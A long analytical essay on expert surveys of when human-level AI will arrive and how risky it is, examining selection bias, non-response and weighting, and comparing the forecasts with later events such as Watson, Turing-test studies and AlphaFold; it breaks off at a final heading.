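Müller and Bostrom argue that experts think superintelligence is likely to come in a few decades and is quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this "should be reason enough" to study its possible impact "before it is too late".

The survey is evidence for what the experts think, but the conclusion also requires that research can reduce the risk. Respondents on average gave HLMI an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but nobody asked them how much research could lower it. If that estimate is right and a decade of work by a hundred people would lower the risk to 17%, few projects could be more valuable. Work that left the risk unchanged would do nothing for safety, even if the risk were 80%.

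The usefulness of early safety research depends partly on how well researchers can predict the design of HLMI. About a third of respondents expected HLMI to draw on methods that were not yet known, so safety work done in 2013 might have concerned the wrong kind of machine. But the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022. If some safety problems take fifteen years to solve, researchers who wait to see the design may start too late. The survey can't show whether starting early is better, because respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive but not how long safety research would take.

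Research on superintelligence also has to be a better use of people and money than the alternatives. Philosophers could instead study pandemics or nuclear war, and programmers could make existing software more reliable. Someone who shared Stephen Muggleton's view that humanity needs AI to deal with its other long-term threats could accept the 18% estimate and still prefer that talented people build AI.

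Müller and Bostrom didn't expect the forecasts to be accurate, but they still treat them as a reason to act. When a precaution is easy to take, it can be enough that informed people take the danger seriously. People who smell gas, for example, call an engineer without first working out the probability of an explosion.

They also offer a more modest argument that doesn't use the survey. They see no convincing reason to expect AI progress to "grind to a halt", although it might need deep new insights, and no convincing reason to assume that superintelligence would benefit humanity. They conclude that people should investigate the future of superintelligence and its risks.

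A reader who distrusts all 170 responses can still accept this version of the argument, which is its great advantage. Its weakness is that similar premises apply to questions that few people would fund much research on. For example, nobody has a compelling reason to say that aliens will never visit the Earth, or that a visit would be good for humanity. One difference is that many informed people give superintelligence a substantial probability within decades, so the survey does help the modest argument. Together the two arguments make a good case for having some people look into the question, but they don't show how many people or how much money it deserves.

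### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the discussion site LessWrong, came closer to asking experts directly. He interviewed 37 of them, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 27 of them, including ten AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers, gave reasonably detailed predictions about dates.

Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". He defined this as AGI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". That definition makes the question relevant to safety research, because it concerns building such a machine without first proving it safe. An expert who answers 1% thinks a proof could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point at most.

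AI Impacts reports that most respondents found extinction implausible, so they apparently thought there was little risk for a proof to remove. It prints an arbitrary selection of their answers. Pat Hayes gave zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Paul Cohen said "near zero", Tim Finin .001, Brandon Rohrer less than 1%, and Peter Gacs near 1%. William Uther didn't think it very likely that machines would run amok as in the *Terminator* films.

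Safety research could be worth doing even if the probability of catastrophe is small. If Finin meant one chance in a thousand, his answer implies an expected loss of 7 million lives if somebody builds such a machine, since about 7 billion people were alive in 2011. Research that removed even a tenth of that risk would be very valuable. But this calculation also assumes that the research would work.

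Some of the experts' answers bear on whether safety research would help. J. Storrs Hall thought extinction unlikely but not inconceivable. He imagined that a military might build an AI into a doomsday device to deter its enemies, and another military might call its bluff. Treaties would probably do more against that danger than proofs about software. Kevin Korb saw "every prospect" of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards humans, if people can build one at all. If he is right, AGI's developers may make it safe in the ordinary course of their work, and separate safety researchers would have less to add. The AGI researcher Pei Wang declined to give a number because he didn't think it made much sense to talk about probability here.

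Michael Dyer put the probability that humans would lose their dominance at 100%. He thought they would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them around. Someone who believes that humans will lose control whatever they do can rate the danger very high and still not support safety research, because the research couldn't prevent the loss.

The experts who gave these answers seem far less worried than the AGI group in the Müller–Bostrom survey, who on average gave existential catastrophe a 24% probability. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, since Dyer's loss of dominance could count as an existential catastrophe without being extinction. When Kruel put his questions to LessWrong readers in a post called *Survey*, he asked instead about a "negative/extremely negative Singularity", which covers many more outcomes. His experts also answered publicly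 under their own names, which may have made them reluctant to predict the end of humanity.

The experts dismissed the danger, but apparently not because they thought advanced AI was far away. Twenty of them gave full numerical estimates of when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The 50% date is five years earlier than the AGI group's date for HLMI.

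### The direct question in later surveys

AI Impacts has directly asked much larger samples how much priority safety research should have. Since 2016 it has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a recurring survey of researchers who publish at the main machine-learning venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth and latest round.

Respondents say whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, on a five-step scale from "much less" to "much more". The form defines safety research as AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the results for the first three rounds. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the 2024 figure in its report on the survey,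 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| ESPAI round | Answers to this question | Wanted more or much more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | At most 1,580 | 72% |

With samples of this size, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 49% to 68%, but it could easily explain the differences among the last three rounds. Support therefore seems to have grown before summer 2022, when AI Impacts ran the second round, and to have changed little since. ChatGPT came out that November, so it can't have caused the increase.

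Another survey suggests the change may have come even earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine-learning researchers in a 2019 survey wanted AI safety to have higher priority. That survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, so its 68% isn't strictly comparable with ESPAI's. The paper also gives the 2016 ESPAI figure as 47% instead of 49%, which doesn't affect the trend.

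Respondents compare the ideal level of safety research with the current level, so the baseline changes from round to round. Safety research probably grew between 2016 and 2023. If it did, the 70% who wanted more in 2023 were comparing against a higher baseline than the 49% in 2016, and the increase may understate how much opinion moved.

Both definitions of safety are much broader than the research Müller and Bostrom had in mind. Someone who wants better ways to detect fake videos can ask for more safety research without thinking about superintelligence. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents in 2024 thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought this about powerful AI with badly set goals. In 2023, half of those asked the priority question saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI. Their answers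 were no different from the others', so the topic of AI bias, at least, doesn't seem to have driven the result.

ESPAI also includes questions about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a problem much closer to Bostrom's concerns. For example, a machine told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by making it harder for patients to join. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

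The argument from risk estimates to research omits this comparison with other work. A researcher can consider a problem important and still want to leave it for later, because nobody knows what the machines will look like or because a hard problem may yield little progress per year of work. The same researcher can consistently say that society should give safety research higher priority, since answering that question doesn't require saying which other work should lose people or money.

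## How the choice of respondents shaped the results

A selection effect distorts results when the people who attend a meeting or answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to go to a conference about it, and the most enthusiastic of them may be more likely to reply. Conference organisers also helped to run all four surveys, so some attendees may have answered partly to please them. There is good evidence that surveying attendees made the forecast dates earlier. The effect of non-response is mostly unknown, and nobody has tested the effect of the organisers' involvement.

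### Who goes to an AGI conference

Sam Freed, who answered the Müller–Bostrom survey, described the attendance effect in a comment on the PT-AI website. He wrote that he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he were not "strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future".

That survey put the same questions to AGI conference participants and to the highly cited TOP100 authors. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 28 years away in the AGI group and 37 in the TOP100 group. But only 29 of the TOP100 authors replied. Even if they were a random sample of such people, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere from the 9th to the 21st of their answers in date order, a range that could easily cover more than a decade. This comparison alone therefore can't establish that the two groups expected different dates. The table in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) obscures the difference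 by mistakenly giving the pooled dates of all 170 responses as those of the TOP100 group.

Better evidence comes from public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others, and compares the years by which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2051 among other AI researchers. Between the two groups of researchers, the most optimistic members differed by only about five years, but the most pessimistic differed by at least 60.

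Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If the groups had held the same views, that figure would have been about 50%. She notes that a colleague sorted the people quickly, mostly from his own knowledge, and probably already knew some of their predictions. The data also cover only people who chose to predict in public, who she says tend to name earlier dates than people who answer surveys. The predictions span at least 12 years, so some of the gap could come from when people made them.

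Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee avoided most of these problems in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint meeting in Prague on human-level AI (HLAI), which included that year's AGI conference. They asked everyone the same main questions, about when AI systems would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. They received 119 complete responses from the attendees they had invited in Stockholm and 45 from those in Prague.

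HLAI attendees gave earlier dates in all five scenarios after controlling for occupation, region and gender. For a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, the estimated coefficient for the conference was −0.774 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, this multiplies the waiting time by about 0.46, so a person in Prague would expect to wait about 28 years if a similar Stockholm attendee expected to wait 60. The multipliers for the other scenarios were between 0.50 and 0.69. HLAI attendees were also more certain, and the gap between their 10% and 90% dates was roughly half that of Stockholm attendees.

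This is strong evidence that people at AGI meetings expect AI sooner than people at other AI conferences. The Prague meeting also included a conference on brain-inspired designs and a workshop on combining neural networks with logic, so it is an imperfect test of the AGI community. Attendance is also a weak guide to any one person's answer, since conference, occupation, region and gender together explained at most 16% of the variation in the 50% dates.

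### Why AGI researchers give earlier dates

An early date may still be correct. Grace suggests that AGI researchers may know more about their subject than others do, in which case people should listen to them. They may also be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. And people who already thought AGI was close would have been more likely to become AGI researchers.

Her last explanation doesn't require anyone to be foolish or badly informed. In an invented example, 100 equally capable researchers each estimate when AGI will arrive. Their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 2060, which happens to be correct, and a standard deviation of 20 years. If only those who expect AGI before 2050 go to work on it, about 31 will, and their average estimate will be about 2037. A survey of only those 31 will give a date about 23 years too early, even though every researcher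 answers honestly and the errors of all 100 cancel out.

Grace considers whether the pattern of predictions could show which explanation is right. Overoptimism about one's own project might shorten everyone's waiting time by the same fraction, such as half. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found a similar pattern, but their model measured differences as ratios, so it would have summarised almost any difference that way. Grace concludes that all three explanations would produce similar-looking graphs and that her data can't separate them. She finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the difference, which seems right.

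The Winter Intelligence poll is a partial exception. AI Impacts argues that its participants probably expected AI sooner than equally expert groups would, because the conference was about AI's effects on the world and would attract people who thought those effects were near. Yet their median 50% date was 2050, the same as the TOP100 group's, and their median 90% date was 80 years later than that group's. Their form described a somewhat more demanding machine, which may partly explain why their dates weren't earlier. Still, people interested in AI's effects on the world don't seem to give early dates as reliably as people working on AGI do.

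Attendance could also have affected the answers about risk. The AGI group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, against 8% in the TOP100 group. The AGI group's list of 111 people included some who had attended a companion meeting on AGI's impacts and risks, but Müller and Bostrom report that only seven had come just for that meeting. If all seven had replied and been certain of catastrophe, the other 65 respondents would still have averaged about 16%, so those seven can't explain the whole difference. Still, an AGI conference held in Oxford alongside a meeting on risk may have attracted researchers who were more worried than those who would have attended one elsewhere.

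### Criticism at the time

The magazine account of the AGI-09 survey appeared in February 2010. On 5 March the blog Apocalyptic AI criticised it in a post called *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010). The post is unsigned, but its author is almost certainly Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Manhattan College. Live Forever Club's page on Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* lists the blog as the book's website. The blogger also mentions his own research among roboticists, and Oxford University Press's page for the book lists interviews with roboticists among its sources.

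The blogger points out that people at an AGI conference are the AI researchers most likely to believe in AGI. He notes that nine of the 21 still expected that superhuman machines would never exist. In his own research, he had found few people who thought such machines were likely soon. A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University told him it was silly to expect a full understanding of human mental abilities within twenty years when nobody yet understood the neural activity of a lobster.

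He also calls the authors' conclusion that their results broadly agreed with the AI@50 poll "simply without merit". In that poll, 82% of voters had answered "more than 50 years" or "never". He is right that the two polls don't agree, but the AI@50 question also set a much higher bar, so differences in audience can't explain all of the disagreement. His own interviews aren't a random sample either. He does accept the authors' final point, that people should take the belief in imminent AGI seriously, but because of its influence on contemporary culture.

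Goertzel and colleagues defended their choice of respondents in advance, arguing that these were the experts "most involved" in building AGI and had so much relevant expertise that their predictions deserved careful consideration. This is a fair reason to survey them, but it doesn't justify generalising from them. In the abstract of their journal article, Baum and colleagues describe AGI-09 as a conference for one specialty within AI, but report that "most experts" expect human-level AI within the coming decades. A reader could easily take those experts to be AI researchers in general. AI Impacts considers the respondents expert but "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

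The Oxford surveyors were more cautious. Sandberg and Bostrom call the Winter Intelligence poll an informal one of "an already self-selected group". Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that earlier surveys had small samples of specific groups, which is partly why they approached four groups instead of one. J. Mark Bishop, who answered their questionnaire and commented on drafts of their paper, still suspected an "over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually worked in AI. The Greek AI association and the TOP100 authors partly meet that condition, and their median 50% dates were only ten years later than the AGI group's.

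### The people who didn't reply

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, was on the list for the PT-AI group because he had given a keynote lecture at Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki. He refused to take part, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in AI, and that even writing such questions showed bias.

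If many sceptics deleted the survey email, as Dreyfus did, the published dates are too early, but the respondents' comments can't show how many did so. Some sceptics answered, including Bishop, who thought HLMI would never exist. One anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go nowhere worthwhile until its researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. Another hoped that people would give up their dreams of robot slaves, as most had given up on holidays on the moon.

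Müller and Bostrom were worried that their survey had missed sceptics, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal email to reply. They left out the Greek association because they couldn't tell which of its members had answered, and the AGI group because it "appears already biased in the opposite direction" from the sceptics.

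Three of the 28 replied, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. Müller and Bostrom report how far these answers were from the average and median of the people in the same group who had already replied. Adding these differences to the published figures recovers the approximate dates:

| Late replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from PT-AI | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | 2245 or 2249 |
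| Two from TOP100, averaged | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |

The PT-AI dates differ depending on whether one starts from the published mean or median, so at least one of the printed numbers must be slightly wrong. The two TOP100 authors were very optimistic, on average giving HLMI an even chance within about 12 years and a 90% chance within 17.

Müller and Bostrom note that three people are too few for a confident judgement, but say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That finding depends partly on whether the replies are compared with the group's mean or its median. They describe the PT-AI reply as earlier than the group's mean and later than its median. They and everyone else use the median as the headline figure, and this person's 50% date was 55 years later than the group's median. So two of the three were earlier than their group's median and one was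 much later. Even if 70% of non-respondents expected HLMI later than the median respondent did, two or more of three chosen at random would still expect it earlier about 22% of the time.

The three people who replied were not a random sample of the 28, because the other 25 ignored the personal email as well. Someone who thinks the questionnaire is a waste of time is probably less likely to give in to a reminder than someone who was merely busy, so the follow-up was unlikely to reach the people it was meant to find. Müller and Bostrom also report only the dates these three gave, so there is no evidence about whether non-respondents were more or less worried about catastrophe.

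### How far non-response could move the answers

Whatever the people who didn't respond thought, the true median date for the AGI group must lie between about the 24th and 78th percentiles of the answers received. There were 111 people on the group's list, so the true median is the 56th date when all 111 are in order. If the 39 people who didn't answer would all have given later dates than everyone who did, the median is the 56th of the 72 dates received, at about the 78th percentile. If all 39 would have given earlier dates, it is the 17th date received, at about the 24th percentile.

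Müller and Bostrom's tables don't give the dates at those percentiles. In the Winter Intelligence poll, which reported quartiles, the middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080. If the AGI group's answers were equally spread out, the range for its true median would span about four decades.

That range covers the most extreme possibilities, and a more realistic bias would matter much less. If two thirds of the 39 non-respondents had 50% dates later than the respondents' median, and their dates were otherwise distributed like the respondents', the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the published answers, which would probably move the date by a few years at most.

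The Winter Intelligence poll's 41% response rate puts no limit on how wrong its median could be. About 50 of the roughly 85 people who could have answered didn't. They were a majority, so if they had all named the year 3000, the true median would be 3000 whatever the 35 respondents wrote. The response rate, which AI Impacts notes as "limiting response bias", does limit the possible share of participants with a given opinion, but not by much. The share who thought human-level AI at least as likely as not by 2050 could have been anything from about a fifth to about four fifths.

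A median has this kind of limit only when more than half of the people reply. The PT-AI group was just under half, with 43 replies from 88 people, and the TOP100, Greek association and AGI-11 groups were far below it. Their low response rates don't make these surveys unusually poor. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own later surveys gives a response rate of 15% for the 2023 round and compares it with 4% for another large survey of researchers. The AGI group's 65% is high for this subject, and none of the other groups is known to have passed half.

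Respondents in the AGI group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, compared with 8% among TOP100 respondents. Another 39 people in the AGI group did not respond. The average for the full group would have been 16% if they had all answered 0%, which is still twice the TOP100 respondents' average, and 51% if they had all answered 100%.

The TOP100 average is much less reliable because 71 of the 100 authors didn't reply. For the full list to match the other group's 24%, those 71 would have had to give catastrophe an average probability of about 31%, nearly four times the respondents' figure. This is possible but unlikely, so non-response probably doesn't explain the whole difference in worry between the two groups.

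### Guests answering their hosts

Conference guests may reply to a survey out of goodwill towards the organiser, which raises the response rate, but they may also shade their answers towards what they think the organiser believes. One anonymous respondent to the Müller–Bostrom survey left only the comment "Great conf. Happy to participate", so goodwill evidently played some part. That goodwill probably did more good than harm if it brought in people with no strong opinions, who might otherwise have ignored the email.

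It is harder to tell whether attendees adjusted their answers to suit whoever ran the survey. Goertzel, who thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI, helped run the AGI-09 and AGI-11 surveys, while Bostrom, who stresses the danger, helped run the Müller–Bostrom survey. The central dates from the AGI conferences were similar whoever asked, so any such adjustment must have been small or in the same direction each time.

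The PT-AI and AGI groups gave existential catastrophe much higher average probabilities than the Greek association and the TOP100 authors did. This fits Müller and Bostrom's division between theoretical and technical groups, but a division between people who had been their guests and people who mostly didn't know them would fit just as well.

The hosts' direct influence still seems unlikely to explain most of the difference. The PT-AI audience was often critical of big claims about AI, and one of its keynote speakers refused to answer at all, so these people don't seem eager to agree with their hosts. Their median 50% date was also closer to the strangers' than to the AGI group's. A more plausible explanation is that people who attend conferences on the philosophy or future of AI have spent more time thinking about how it might go wrong. The surveyors could have separated these explanations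 by sending half of each group an invitation from the hosts and the other half the same invitation from an unknown polling company.

### The AGI group's weight in the combined results

Müller and Bostrom counted every response equally when they combined the groups, so the AGI group supplied 42% of the total. That share resulted from the lengths of the four lists and each group's response rate, not from a decision about how much weight the group should have. They gave the AGI group more influence than any other, even though they had judged it too biased to include in the check on non-respondents.

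Their published group averages allow other weightings:

| How the groups are combined | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Existential catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every response counts equally (as published) | 31% | 18% |
| Each group counts for a quarter | 28% | 14% |
| Every response counts equally, without the AGI group | 27% | 12% |
| Each group counts by the number of people on its list | 25% | 12% |
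| TOP100 only | 21% | 8% |

The "one in three" chance of a bad outcome in the paper's abstract falls to roughly one in four under some of these choices, and to one in five for the highly cited authors. The figure for existential catastrophe depends even more on these choices, because the groups disagreed about it more. The probability of a good or extremely good outcome rises only from 52% to 54% when the four groups are weighted equally.

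None of these weightings is correct. To estimate the opinion of AI researchers overall, a surveyor would need to know how many of them resemble each group. AGI researchers were a small minority of the field, which suggests giving them a weight well below 42%. But the TOP100 list isn't a cross-section of the field either. Someone who thinks AGI researchers have the most relevant knowledge might give them more weight.

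The combined median date also depends on who was surveyed. The published 50% date of 2040 matches the AGI group's median, while the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Leaving out the AGI group would almost certainly make the combined date later, but how much later depends on the individual answers. The four group medians average 2047, a rough guide to what equal weighting might give. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as "around 2040-2050", which is a fairer summary than 2040 alone.

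### A biased sample of AI researchers can still describe the AGI community

The surveys didn't need to represent AI researchers in general if the aim was to learn what people at AGI conferences believed. Surveying only attendees was then the right choice, and their optimism is part of what the surveys set out to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom took this position in Oxford, writing on their form that the poll would informally elicit "this conference's views". The attendance effect is then not a flaw, but non-response still matters.

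In their letter to the TOP100 authors, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". No group met that standard, but the AGI group came closest, with answers from 72 of the 111 people on its list. At least 32% of the 111 must have given HLMI an even chance or better by 2040. If the 39 who did not answer resembled those who did, the share was about half or a little more.

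This counterargument is much weaker for AGI-11. Mills reports that the survey email drew 60 replies. If it went to 200 people, the share of all recipients who considered AGI a net positive could have been anywhere from 26% to 96%. A figure near the published 85% is still the best guess, because AGI enthusiasts had no obvious reason to reply more often than worried attendees. The same calculation is impossible for AGI-09 because nobody recorded how many attendees received the form or turned it down.

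The three AGI surveys produced similar dates, which makes it somewhat less likely that non-response greatly distorted the results. The surveyors used paper forms, an ordinary email and personal links with reminders, which probably missed different people. But some of the same enthusiasts may have answered every time, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate samples.

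Even if every attendee had responded, the surveys would have missed people who had left the AGI community. For example, a programmer who spent ten years on AGI and concluded that it was hopeless would probably have stopped attending the conferences, and so would not have received the questionnaires.

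## How the answers compare with events since

Only one forecast in the four surveys could be checked within weeks. On 16 January 2011, Winter Intelligence participants estimated the chance that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of *Jeopardy!* a month later, which it did. The other forecasts are harder to judge because people still disagree about whether some of the predicted machines exist.

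### Watson

Sandberg and Bostrom report answers between 30% and 90%, with a median of 64.5%, and describe most participants as only mildly confident that Watson would win. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50%, and people from business and general academia were the least, with 70%. AI researchers were in between, but none of these differences was statistically significant. One participant had confused a training match with the real one and thought Watson had already won.

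A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The median forecast scores (1 − 0.645)² = 0.126. The most confident participant scores 0.01 and the least confident 0.49.

Luck accounts for much of the median forecast's good score. The forecast scored 0.126 because Watson won, but it would have scored 0.416 if Watson had lost. If Watson's true chance of winning was 64.5%, the forecast's expected score was 0.229, barely better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get.

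One event also provides very little evidence about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Someone who always says 99% would have scored almost perfectly on Watson. It would take about 90 of a person's 64.5% forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence whether they come true that often or only half the time.

The group's median scored better than its members did on average. If one person gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens and another gives 80%, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Similarly, the poll's mean forecast of 60.32% scores 0.157, so the participants' scores must have averaged at least 0.157.

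### The Turing test

The median AGI-09 respondent gave 2040 as the date by which a machine had a 50% chance of passing the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that a machine had passed a five-minute version. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

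*AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press article on the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives the other results. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and the rest recruited online.

| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
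| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

ELIZA, the 1960s program that one AGI-09 respondent suspected his fellow attendees of having in mind, still beat a real person in almost a quarter of its games, which shows how low the bar is. The researchers also ran a 15-minute replication, but the hour-long test that the surveyors suggested to those who asked would give judges much more time to identify a machine.

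In a Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people each question a human and GPT-5.2 in writing. The games were much longer, lasting 30 to 100 minutes with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen expected the judges to do better than chance, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had the model write its own persona prompt from the instructions given to the human players. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

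An hour of this game involves less than an hour of conversation, though, because the judges asked only about five questions each on average and were also answering somebody else's questions. The researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, and the small sample made that easier. If Finnish judges can spot the machine two times out of three, an experiment of this size has only about an even chance of showing it.

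Many of the judges also relied on poor clues. In about a third of the rounds they judged mainly by language, often treating slang as a sign of a human author, and they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for the known weaknesses of language models, but they did this in only 24 of the 178 rounds. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Judges who knew how these models fail would presumably do better than the people in either study, who were students, online volunteers and members of a university's participant pool. The AGI-09 respondent who had always imagined expert judges could therefore say that his version of the test remains unsettled.

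The group was too cautious about the easier version of the test. A straight line between its median dates for a 10% chance (2020) and a 50% chance (2040) gives a 20% chance of a pass by 2025. The nine respondents who expected a pass within ten to twenty years were right.

Some of their colleagues had argued that the Turing test would come late because a machine would have to fake human irrationality and emotion. They were right that faking would be needed. Benjamin Bergen, who co-wrote the American study, says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that they did much worse without a persona. Goertzel and colleagues had seen no compelling reason to "spend time and money" on teaching a computer to hide its abilities, but it took only a page or so of instructions to a model that companies had built for other purposes.

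The Turing test has also lost much of its standing as a sign of AGI. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people thought for decades that the test was nearly impossible to pass and that passing it would be a strong sign of AGI. Bergen now thinks it increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the traditional version can't reliably detect AGI, and proposes a replacement. The AGI-09 questions about risk assumed that a machine that passed would be an AGI, since they concerned the "first AGI that can pass the Turing test". Companies built the first machines to pass, but if those machines aren't AGIs, the scenarios in the questions haven't happened yet.

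### School exams and Nobel-quality science

By 2023, language models were passing school and university exams far above the level of a nine-year-old. If the third-grade milestone only requires passing an exam, a machine reached it well before the group's median date of 2030. On that reading, the milestone also came before the Turing test, which is the order the medians had suggested.

Goertzel and colleagues worded the milestone as "solving problems as well as a third grade elementary school student", which could mean much more than passing an exam. A nine-year-old can find a lost shoe, work out why a friend is upset and learn a new card game by watching two rounds. One AGI-09 respondent had already warned that a machine might pass the exam without matching the child, and people now disagree about language models on much the same grounds. Those impressed by the models point to the problems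 they solve, while skeptics can reply that an exam isn't a fair test of a machine trained on most of the textbooks.

The median AGI-09 respondent gave 2045 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of a machine "performing Nobel-quality scientific work". The best-known candidate is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who had spoken at the Winter Intelligence conference on how to build AGI, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for this work.

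Whether AlphaFold meets this milestone depends on who did the work. AlphaFold made the predictions that the Nobel committee honoured, but people chose the problem, designed the network and trained it on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades determining. Microscopes and particle accelerators have also been indispensable to Nobel-winning research, and they are not considered scientists. The respondents who expected this milestone late were probably imagining a system that would choose its own question and method. AlphaFold excels at one specialised task, so it is what the AGI community called narrow AI.

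### What the absence of HLMI would mean

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by its ability to do "most" human professions, and the vagueness of "most" matters more now than it did in 2012. Most of the world's workers farm, build, drive, cook, sell things or look after people, and no machine does most of those jobs as well as they do. HLMI therefore doesn't exist if "most" is measured by number of workers. The case that it does exist, or nearly does, is much stronger if only desk professions count. One respondent was already leaning towards "perhaps already" when the survey took place.

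AGI, the broader idea, is no easier to define. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, asked at the start of 2026 whether this would be the year "we finally achieve AGI", so he evidently thought nobody had yet. He also called AGI a term of hype. A product can meet a company's definition of AGI but not its critics', so both can describe it accurately and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

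Someone who accepted the AGI group's median dates would have given HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. How much should they change their mind if HLMI, on the stricter reading, still doesn't exist at the end of 2026?

The dates don't determine how the probability is spread between them. The simplest assumption is that it rises in a straight line from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040, or about 2.2 percentage points a year. By the end of 2026 it would be 10% + 4 × 2.2%, or about 19%.

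If the machine hasn't arrived, that 19% no longer counts, and the remaining 81% is scaled up to 100%. The new 50% date is the year when the original forecast reaches 59.5%, which is the 19% plus half of the remaining 81%. The original forecast reaches 50% in 2040 and then rises by 1.6 points a year, so it reaches 59.5% about six years later, in 2046.

The same calculation works for the other three groups:

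| Group | Chance of HLMI by the end of 2026 | Original 50% date | 50% date if HLMI hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 19% | 2040 | 2046 |
| PT-AI | 15% | 2048 | 2054 |
| EETN | 18% | 2050 | 2060 |
| TOP100 | 13% | 2050 | 2053 |

The AGI group's date for an even chance of HLMI moves six years later, from 2040 to about 2046. In December 2012 this person expected to wait 28 years for that even chance, and at the end of 2026 she would still expect to wait about 20. Her probability of HLMI by 2040 falls from 50% to 38%.

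This adjustment uses only the fact that HLMI hasn't appeared. A real person would also have noticed the AI systems built since the survey. Someone who in 2012 thought a machine that could hold a conversation was decades away might well, after seeing one, make her HLMI date earlier by more than the six years. Another might think that these machines learn too differently from people to lead to HLMI at all, and make the date later by much more than that.

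Events since the surveys also give little evidence of which group was better informed. The AGI group's dates implied an 81% chance that HLMI would still not exist at the end of 2026, and the TOP100 group's implied 87%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now lean towards the TOP100 group by about 52 to 48. If HLMI did exist, that person should lean towards the AGI group by about 59 to 41.

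### Why a missed 10% date refutes nobody

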